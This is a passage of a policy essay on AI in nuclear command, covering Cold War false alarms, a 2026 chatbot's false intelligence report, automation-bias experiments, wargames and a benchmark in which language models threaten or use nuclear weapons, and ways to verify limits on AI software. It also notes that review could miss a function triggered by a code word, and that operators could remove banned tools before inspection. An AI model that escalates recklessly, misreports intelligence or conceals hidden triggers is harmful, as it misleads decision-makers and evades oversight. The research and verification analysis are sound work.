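The Soviet alarm is the most famous case and the least well documented. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes how a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he told them it was a false alarm.

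Petrov later explained that a country starting a nuclear war would not fire only five missiles, and that he distrusted the new system. Ground radars showed no missiles, but they could not detect any until they rose above the horizon, so at first this was weak evidence of a false alarm. Petrov put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Much of this account comes from his own recollections, and retellings vary. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors at all.

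Political tensions at the time made an attack easier to believe. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, and a US presidential advisory board later reviewed that year's tensions in a report called "The Soviet War Scare", according to Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Petrov still doubted the alarm because of the number of missiles it showed. The same reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack that officers expected.

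The evidence does not establish that Petrov saved the world, though he is often credited with it. If he had reported an attack, his superiors might have believed him, but they might also have waited for radar confirmation.

### Spring 2026: a chatbot and a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported on CNN on 18 September that the claim was false, citing four anonymous sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. A Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.

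The analyst also used AI to write up this result in the usual form of an intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake. CNN reported that they did so "only just before the planned operation" (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*).

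One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but several more steps would have had to follow a boarding before a war began, let alone a nuclear one. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

The military has not given its own account. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond either. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently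 establish what happened.

Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. That fits the known facts, although CNN's report does not show how much the analyst checked. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the data behind it.

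### Human judgement or redundancy

A person was in the loop in all four cases, since launching a missile or sending a boarding party required human orders. The cases differ in what that person could check.

| Case | Source of the error | What exposed it | Was a person in the loop enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Test software on the live display | Satellites and radars that showed no attack | Yes, with separate sensor data and almost six minutes |
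| June 1980 | Probably a faulty chip | Satellites and radars that showed no attack | Yes, with separate sensor data |
| September 1983 | A satellite that misread sunlight | An officer's doubts, before radar could settle the matter | Yes, though the officer was close to guessing |
| Spring 2026 | A chatbot's misidentification of cargo | Officials who went back to the underlying intelligence | Only at the last moment |

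In 1979, Brown credited both people and machines. He wrote that the duplicate warning paths had provided "the basis for correct decisions", and praised a design that let human judgement override computer mistakes. After the alarms of June 1980, he emphasised the role of people more. He told Carter that another malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irretrievable action.

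According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan thinks this was too optimistic. He argues that officers might have launched bombers or done something worse if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. He also criticises defence officials for blaming cheap chips and individual mistakes instead of the design of the command system. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that the option to launch under attack, which entered American war plans in the late 1970s, weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation.

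Others think critics exaggerate the danger. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses a Senate committee's investigation to argue that the false warnings did not come close to causing war. Huessy is defending land-based missiles against the charge that they are on a hair trigger, but the record of 1979 partly supports him, because the alarm ended well below the level at which Carter would have had to make a decision.

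Without separate sensor data, the officers of 1979 would have had only a convincing picture of an attack. A simple program that required satellites and radars to agree would have rejected the alarm even without the officers, so redundancy seems to have mattered more that day than their judgement. Such a program would have rejected the Soviet alarm too, but only after waiting for the radars. Petrov had to answer sooner and had little else to rely on, so his judgement mattered most.

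Neither safeguard worked properly at first in the case of the Chinese ship. The chatbot had drawn on two kinds of intelligence, which might have looked like corroboration, but one model had processed both and produced a single conclusion. Readers of the finished report had nothing to check that conclusion against until someone went back to the sources.

### How far four cases can be generalised

All four cases ended without disaster, but they may be a biased sample, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war might have left no one to record it. A run of successes is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If officers had a one-in-five chance of wrongly accepting each serious false alarm, they would still have about an 11 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

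In conventional war, human involvement did not prevent an American strike from hitting a school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes it to outdated data that had probably been fed into the AI-enabled Maven targeting system, whose role is still under question.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how typical the famous alarms were. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote after the November 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. A third false alert in 1980, on 28 May, stayed out of the public record for decades, and its details were still classified when the Archive wrote about it. If officers routinely dismissed many minor alarms, their everyday record was better than the famous cases suggest, but that record would be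 weak evidence of how they would behave in a crisis.

Only the 2026 case involves modern AI, and it concerned a ship search rather than a nuclear warning. The older machines made errors that were easy to contradict, such as showing 200 missiles on a screen when radar showed none. A language model's mistake can be harder to notice because the text reads well and may fit what people already fear. These cases cannot show how readily people accept such output, but experiments can test it.

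### What human control would have to include

All four cases would comply with a pledge that a human must decide whether to use force. To make that person an effective check, a rule would have to protect access to independent evidence, such as separate satellite and radar reports, including reports that a working sensor has detected nothing. Text that AI helped to write could carry a label and links to its source material. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Feng (2026) quotes a Chinese AI specialist who also recommends the traditional practice of checking several sources. According to CNN, the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

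Officers would also need time to use that evidence. A government can't change a missile's flight time, but it can give officers longer by deciding not to launch on a warning that only one kind of sensor supports, even if it loses some of its silos while waiting for evidence from another.

The people on duty need the authority to say that they do not believe a machine's warning. Petrov had this authority in practice, although investigators later criticised him for not filling in his log during the alarm. If a command punishes officers for missed attacks but never for false alarms, they learn to pass every warning upwards.

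Human control over the launch decision also does not cover the steps that forces take before it. In 1979 and 1980, aircraft took off or started their engines while officers were still working out whether the attack was real. Reporters asked at the time whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert and react to it. An unnamed defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. A rule could require a second sensor to confirm an attack before forces take any alert measure that a rival can observe, but forces that wait on the ground are easier to destroy if the attack is real.

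Rivals will sometimes find out about such errors anyway. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government said it was not satisfied. Shen Yi of Fudan University told Feng that the United States and China could cooperate to prevent technical failures from escalating, and that they could do so without sharing algorithms or military models. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 could serve that purpose once they settle what counts as an incident.

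## What experiments with people and language models show

Requiring a human to decide makes nuclear use safer only if the human corrects some of the machine's mistakes. The Cold War alarms provided only a few tests of this, with older machines. Experiments can test it on hundreds of people and thousands of AI answers, but without the danger of a real alarm.

### How often people follow wrong advice

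In 2022, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment on automation bias with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

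People switched more often when they believed the source was well tested. Automation bias also varied with people's knowledge of AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, where people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it.

Few of those 9,000 people will work in a command centre. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended, using the easier pictures, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. The cadets did so in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group.

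Those figures understate the problem because the AI was right in many of the trials, leaving no mistake to follow. Kahn and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the trials with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and trust in AI. By the model's estimates, cadets gave up their own answer for a wrong one in 8.3 per cent of these trials, even with the evidence in front of them, and the public did so in 18.2 per cent.

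Kahn and colleagues think West Point's teaching about AI and about decisions under pressure probably explains the cadets' lower rate, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and members of the public had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. None of the cadets had served as an officer or worked a nuclear warning shift.

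People can also err by rejecting good advice. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after dismissing their combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian aircraft. In the experiment, cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, 44 and 45 per cent of trials, so whatever protected the cadets from over-trust did not seem to reduce distrust. But the measure probably exaggerates distrust. The 516 trials in the cadets' results are close to the total number of easier pictures for which they would have received any AI advice, so the count seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

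### What this means for a human check

Participants in these experiments formed their own judgement before they saw the AI's. An officer in a warning centre may see the AI's score or summary first, and so have no judgement of their own to compare it with. A rule on human control could require duty officers to record a judgement from the sensor data before the AI's assessment appears on the screen. This would take some of the few minutes available, but it would make the human check more independent than signing a finished report.

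Official approval of a system also affects how people treat it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told that the source was well tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, but it also makes people less likely to catch the system's rare mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies.

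The experiments tested only whether people accept a false statement. Participants always received a recommendation before they could revise their answers, so the experiments could not show whether people notice what a machine has left out. A summary that reports a missile launch but omits that the radars have detected nothing contains no false sentence for an officer to reject. The West Point results may therefore be weak evidence about the kind of error that matters most for AI summaries.

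### Language models in simulated crises

What models tend to advise matters if people sometimes follow their bad advice. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options and found the models more aggressive.

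In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games loosely based on the early Cold War. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

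At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved giving ground, even when they were losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. One model, Gemini, chose it once, and the other two cases resulted from a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one.

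GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight of its games with a time limit. Payne suggests that training had given it a preference for restraint that the prospect of certain defeat could override. However, the deadlines came with different stories, including an imminent first strike and the overthrow of the government, so the time limit may not have caused the whole change.

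The game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Threats against cities had limited effect until one side had used a nuclear weapon. In the first-strike scenario, both models read in the prompt that whoever struck first "will likely survive and dominate". A human player trying to win might have made similar choices, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

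### A benchmark with almost no nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They cast real countries as the decision-maker and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

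Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined share of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The answers depended heavily on which country the model was advising. Averaged across models, the share of nuclear threats or use was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and some models referred to them, such as China's policy of no first use. The difference could still mislead American planners who used such a model to play North Korea in an exercise. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned the option of a strategic nuclear strike had a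 smaller effect. The share rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and did not clearly change for the other five models.

Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Consistency also did not guarantee caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation but recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of cases.

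### Why the two studies disagree

Payne's 95 per cent is the share of games in which anyone used a nuclear weapon, while Jensen and colleagues' 2 per cent is the share of single answers in which a model chose to use one. This difference explains part of the gap. Payne's games contained about 650 choices, or 31 per game. If models chose nuclear use 2 per cent of the time, and each choice were independent, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent.

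GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the large difference between their results. The scoring, deadlines and opponents in Payne's games probably pushed the models towards escalation. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time, so one dangerous move often led to another, which cannot happen in a benchmark of single questions.

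The benchmark better shows how a model might respond when an analyst asks it one question. Payne's games are closer to a crisis in which officials consult a model for days while the enemy reacts. Both studies found that models threaten nuclear use far more readily than they start an all-out nuclear war, and that behaviour in one setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games could have judged it too passive to be dangerous. Those games would have been the wrong test because a real missile warning always comes with a deadline.

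It is less clear how models compare with people. The 2024 experiment found experts less aggressive than models, but it had no nuclear options, and the benchmark has no human answers. Human players sometimes use nuclear weapons in wargames. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite exercises that Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues held with military officers, officials and academics. In one scenario, 11 to 21 per cent of the groups that could exploit a cyber weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system launched a nuclear attack. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, but notes that the human record is short and may reflect luck.

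None of these studies put a model and a human decision-maker together in a nuclear crisis. The aircraft experiments measured how people respond to advice about a picture, and the simulations measured what models do when nobody checks them. Jensen and colleagues list combining the two as future work. Until someone runs such a study, nobody can say how often an officer would adopt a model's recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike.

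### Would a leader listen to a model?

Some critics think the simulations address a situation that will never arise. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary aimed partly at Payne's study, argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life, or follow its advice against their own judgement. It argues that leaders seldom lack confidence in themselves, and that authoritarian ones are especially unwilling to share power. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

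This is convincing about the final decision, which Payne agrees nobody proposes to leave to language models. But a leader's judgement depends on what other people report, and those people may have used AI. In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI predictions and recommendations to inform decisions about going to war, while humans remain the formal "final arbiters". They argue that officials may mistake a language model's output for considered judgement, and defer to it even more, because it imitates human reasoning so well.

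The false report about the Chinese ship spread in roughly this way, starting with an analyst rather than a commander. Companies are also selling models for work near the top of the chain of command. According to Erskine and Miller, Scale AI, which helped to produce the benchmark, has promoted a version of Meta's Llama to military planners and decision-makers. Erskine and Miller call direct use in decisions about war "imminent and inevitable", but that is still a forecast, and no public evidence shows a nuclear-armed government relying on a model in this way.

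The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because the AI Frontiers commentary also warns that AI errors and deception could lead humans to miscalculate. If the commentary is right about leaders, rules would do more good further down the chain, where an analyst or duty officer decides whether to pass on what a model wrote.

### Experiments without real stakes

Participants in the aircraft experiments risked nothing by giving a wrong answer. In a real alarm, fear might make officers check more carefully, or make them seize on whatever answer the screen shows. The crew of the Vincennes were under extreme stress, and they trusted their own mistaken judgement over the machine's output. The cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a nuclear duty officer would accept a false warning.

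Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves. The cadets who heard that a source was well tested were chosen at random, so the description must have caused most of the difference in how often cadets switched. Stress could change the size of that effect, but it seems unlikely to make official approval irrelevant. The comparison between cadets and the public is weaker because the two groups differed in many ways besides training.

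Models have no lives to lose in a simulation or in a real crisis, so for them the objection becomes that they may choose dramatic moves because the prompt reads like a game or a thriller. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios were artificial and that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Payne answers the criticism that the Cold War details steered the models by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently with the same details. This shows that the details did not determine the outcome, but they could still have pushed all three towards escalation.

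The benchmark is artificial in a different way, because its fixed options leave out alliance consultations, private messages and requests for more information. When the researchers allowed "None of the above" in a small sample, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions. All the prompts were in English, and Jensen and colleagues cite another study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. A command centre's model would have its own instructions, documents and software tools, any of which could also change its advice.

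### Threats that a machine would carry out

The experiments so far concern governments that want a human check but may not get an effective one. A government might also remove the check deliberately, to make its threats more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe when carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window is more likely to win, and a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer might gain the same advantage.

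In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea on two samples of the British public and one of members of Parliament. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, humans kept control of the launch, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detected a NATO attack. The table shows how the automated threat compared with the human one.

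| Sample | More believable? | Less support for defying it? | More fear of accidental use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | Yes, by about 13 points |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear difference | Yes |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No | Yes, by about 9 points | No |

Schwartz and Horowitz summarised the result in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) by saying that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". The first sample supports both claims, but the other two each support only one. The politicians put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent in both versions, yet were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was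 involved, or thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

The wording also seems to matter. The first sample read that "a computer—rather than Putin—would make the final decision". Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence for the later samples because a real system might let humans override it, and they also dropped the matching sentence about Putin having the final say. With the softer wording, automation no longer clearly made the second sample less willing to defy the threat. An automated threat may therefore work best when humans have the least control, which is the arrangement that pledges of human control are meant to prevent.

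These results suggest that governments may give up some bargaining power when they promise not to let software decide on nuclear war, although critics of those pledges argue that governments lose nothing by making them. Such a loss would make the promise more valuable to their rivals but also harder to keep in a crisis. The temptation to break it is limited, because between 42 and 47 per cent of the first sample still supported defying the threat, and a state that automates its launch runs the same risk of an accidental war as its enemy. Russia had made no pledge of human control when Schwartz and Horowitz designed the study, but it has since promised "decisive" human involvement, so openly automating a launch would now break that promise.

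The participants also had a certainty that real governments would lack, because in the scenario British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automated system was switched on. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy this way would have to prove that no human could stop the launch, and the enemy might reasonably suspect a hidden override.

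## Whether compliance with limits on AI could be verified

A government that promised to limit AI in its nuclear forces would have to prove that a program is absent, and programs leave no visible trace on a missile or a bunker. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, Lin (2025) concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable", and argues that the problems would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

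Suppose two rivals agree on a narrow rule that no AI tool in their warning centres may merge or summarise satellite and radar reports before the duty officer has seen the originals. Even if they also agreed on what counts as an AI tool, each government would want to know whether the other was keeping the rule.

### What inspectors counted under New START

Until it expired in February 2026, New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice. Ten of these inspections were for missile, submarine or bomber bases, and the other eight were for places such as storage depots, repair shops and test ranges. At a missile base, the hosts first told the inspectors how many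 warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads themselves. The hosts could cover the warheads to protect secrets, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* allowed each team simple tools: tape measures, torches, tamper-proof seals and neutron detectors. Inspectors could check the permanent identifier on every missile and bomber against the data its owner had supplied. The hosts could impound any equipment they thought could be used for purposes unconnected with the inspection, and inspectors could not use their own electronic devices at the site. A team inspecting software would need the kind of equipment that these rules excluded.

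Between visits, each country watched the other with satellites and other intelligence systems, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. These mattered even more after Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the State Department still judged that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, though it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. American officials could judge this without visiting a Russian base because silos, submarines and bombers are large objects, but a satellite cannot show which program an underground computer is running.

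### Rehearsals with mock warheads

New START inspectors counted warheads but did not watch them being dismantled. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states with and without nuclear weapons, has worked on the harder task of verifying dismantlement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation that takes part, describes a 14-step framework that includes dismantling the warhead. In September 2019, about 30 experts from 13 countries rehearsed this stage at a research centre in Jülich, Germany. The Global Partnership, an international group that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, reports that they used substitute radioactive material and followed the security rules of a fictional nuclear-armed state.

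France and Germany organised a second exercise there in April 2022. According to the University of Hamburg's *International Exercise on Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), seven participants played inspectors, and the mock warhead contained barium and californium instead of plutonium. The exercise focused on the chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that the object inspectors watch being taken apart is the one removed from the missile. That June, more than 50 people from 19 countries met in Brussels to work through the transport and long-term storage of warheads on paper (NTI 2022).

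Britain and Norway earlier studied how to inspect a warhead without learning its design. The UK Government (2010) reports on three years of joint work, including an information barrier and a 2009 exercise in managed access. An information barrier is a device that takes a sensitive measurement but displays only whether the object passed an agreed test. Under managed access, the hosts control what visitors see and where they go.

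The closest precedent for verifying a ban on software is a March 2023 experiment in Menzingen, Switzerland, where the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and its partners tested ways to confirm that a site held no nuclear weapons. According to Open Nuclear Network (2023), which supplied satellite images, the instruments found neither nuclear material nor significant shielding in an empty container, and they registered an anomaly when the container held depleted uranium. This worked because nuclear material emits radiation and anything thick enough to block the radiation is itself detectable, but an AI model has no comparable signature.

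The hosts in these exercises wanted the inspections to succeed, so the results are better evidence that inspectors can work without learning secrets than that they would catch a host determined to cheat.

### Why the methods transfer poorly

Two warning consoles can look identical and draw almost the same power but run completely different software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that nothing equivalent exists for AI. Researchers are trying to explain what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive.

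Operators can also change software quickly. When a New START team went straight from one inspection to another, the hosts had up to 24 hours to take it to the next site. That left little time to hide a large missile, particularly with restrictions on what could leave the site. But an operator could delete a banned program in minutes and reinstall it after the inspectors had left.

Even a perfect record of the software would not show how much it influenced a decision. Suppose an officer reads an AI summary, looks at the radar display and reports an attack. Inspectors might establish what was on each screen and when, but the officer may not know whether the summary or the display was decisive. A rule about what the officer must see is therefore easier to check than one limiting AI's influence.

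The most serious obstacle to verification is the access inspectors would need. To check whether a program merges satellite and radar reports, they would have to see its inputs, which could reveal the faintest launch the satellites can detect or gaps in radar coverage. Other parts of the system contain targets, and the code may have flaws that an enemy could use to disable the system. Inspectors can count warheads under cloth covers without seeing their design, but there is no obvious way to inspect code while keeping its secrets hidden.

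Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often point out that AI is digital, hard to detect and useful throughout the economy. Hatz replies that such differences can be instructive, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. For inspections, the lesson is that counting works when the items are hard to move, hard to disguise and safe to show to inspectors.

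### Checking 20 consoles out of 100

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the software staying in place. Suppose that a warning centre has 100 consoles, that five of them run a banned tool, and that inspectors check 20 at random. They miss the violation only if all five banned consoles are among the 80 that they leave alone. The chance of that is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32,

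so the inspectors find at least one banned console about 68 per cent of the time. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Consoles checked | Assumption | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The tool stays in place and inspectors always recognise it | 68% |
| 45 | The same | 95% |
| 20 | Inspectors recognise the tool only half the time | 41% |
| 20 | The operators have a 95% chance of removing every copy first | 3% |

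A 68 per cent chance of detection might well deter a government that feared exposure, and inspectors could raise it by checking more consoles. Disguising the tool makes detection considerably less likely, which supports Lin's argument that an adversary could easily hide what a piece of code is for. Removing the tool before an inspection lowers the chance far more, and extra visits would not help much, because operators with a reliable way of removing it can do so every time.

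The usual way to prevent changes to a site before inspectors arrive is to freeze it. The Menzingen experiment tested whether satellites could monitor such a freeze by photographing the site at different times of day. Freezing software would mean cutting network connections and keeping staff off their keyboards, but a warning centre has to keep watching for missiles. Inspectors would therefore need evidence of what the consoles had been running before anyone knew of the visit.

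### Declarations and demonstrations

The easiest first step is for each state to declare its warning programs, what they do and which of them contain AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its whole scheme on such declarations. A verifier has to check that the declared uses are described accurately and follow the rules, that known computers are not doing undeclared work, and that there are no hidden computers. A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so strengthening the others adds little.

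On its own, a declaration can expose a violation only if the state admits to it or someone later finds evidence that contradicts the declaration. Su and colleagues think it likely that some contractors or subcontractors in the nuclear supply chain will adopt AI, so a defence ministry might sign an inaccurate declaration in good faith because it doesn't know everything in its own equipment. But other methods can test what a state declares, and a government caught in a specific lie has fewer excuses than one that said nothing.

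In a demonstration, the hosts would run a simulated alarm in front of visitors. The visitors could watch the satellite and radar reports of a launch arrive separately and ask a duty officer to find the original data. This would reveal a centre with no separate radar display, or officers who did not know how to use it, but not a summarising tool that the operators had switched off for the day.

Demonstrations are much better at showing that something exists than that it does not. States could therefore write a rule as a requirement instead of a ban. For example, it is easier to demonstrate that every duty officer has a separate radar display than that no officer uses an AI summary, although an officer with both might look only at the summary.

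### Code review behind an information barrier

The British and Norwegian work on warheads suggests how reviewers could check code directly for banned functions without learning secrets. Both sides would first inspect a computer and seal it. The hosts would then load their warning software, and the computer would run tests that both sides had agreed on. One test might simulate satellites reporting a launch while radars report none, and check that both reports reach the officer's screen unaltered. The computer would display only "pass" or "fail", and the hosts would keep the code.

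Baker and colleagues describe similar arrangements for commercial AI, in which a lot of information can enter a secure computer but very little can leave. Another way to do this is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety evaluations. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and a nuclear command system would attract the most skilled attackers.

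Such a review could detect a program that breaks the rule in one of the agreed tests. It could miss a function that activates only in circumstances nobody thought to test, such as when a message contains a particular code word. It also covers only the software that the hosts chose to submit, which may differ from what the consoles normally run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections of data centres and chip stores as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites earlier work by Brundage and colleagues on much stricter auditing, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, which they judged "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Nuclear command would probably need auditing nearly that strict.

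### Attestation by the computer itself

Attestation could show whether the program on duty is the same as the reviewed one. After the review, the sealed computer would calculate the program's cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the program. Each console would contain a chip that allows only approved system software to start, a feature called secure boot. The chip would record the fingerprint of every program the console ran and sign the record with a secret key the operators could not read. Inspectors would later compare the recorded fingerprints with the approved one.

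This would address the main weakness in the sampling example. Operators could still delete the banned tool before a visit, but the signed records would show that they had used it. If the records were reliable, checking 20 consoles would again give the inspectors a 68 per cent chance of detecting its use.

The method would miss a laptop next to the console, or an AI service that an approved program used over the network. It would also miss some changes in how people use approved software. For example, an office program with a built-in language model would have the same fingerprint whether an officer used it to correct spelling or summarise missile warnings. Records of the inputs could reveal the difference, but the hosts most want to keep those inputs secret.

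Each side would also have to trust the chip. A government would worry that a chip made by its rival contained a hidden way into its warning system, and the rival would worry that a chip the government made itself signed false records. Such chips offer the clearest view of what a computer is doing, but Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among their severe security problems. They expect states could get around the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

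Researchers have begun looking for designs that rely less on a trusted chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world instead of its individual processors. This would provide raw evidence of how the computers were used, but other tests would be needed to interpret it. In a warning centre, a monitor on the main connection could show that a console had contacted an outside AI service. It would be less useful for detecting a model running entirely inside the centre, and few commanders would want a rival's recording device on their main connection.

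### Monitoring computing power

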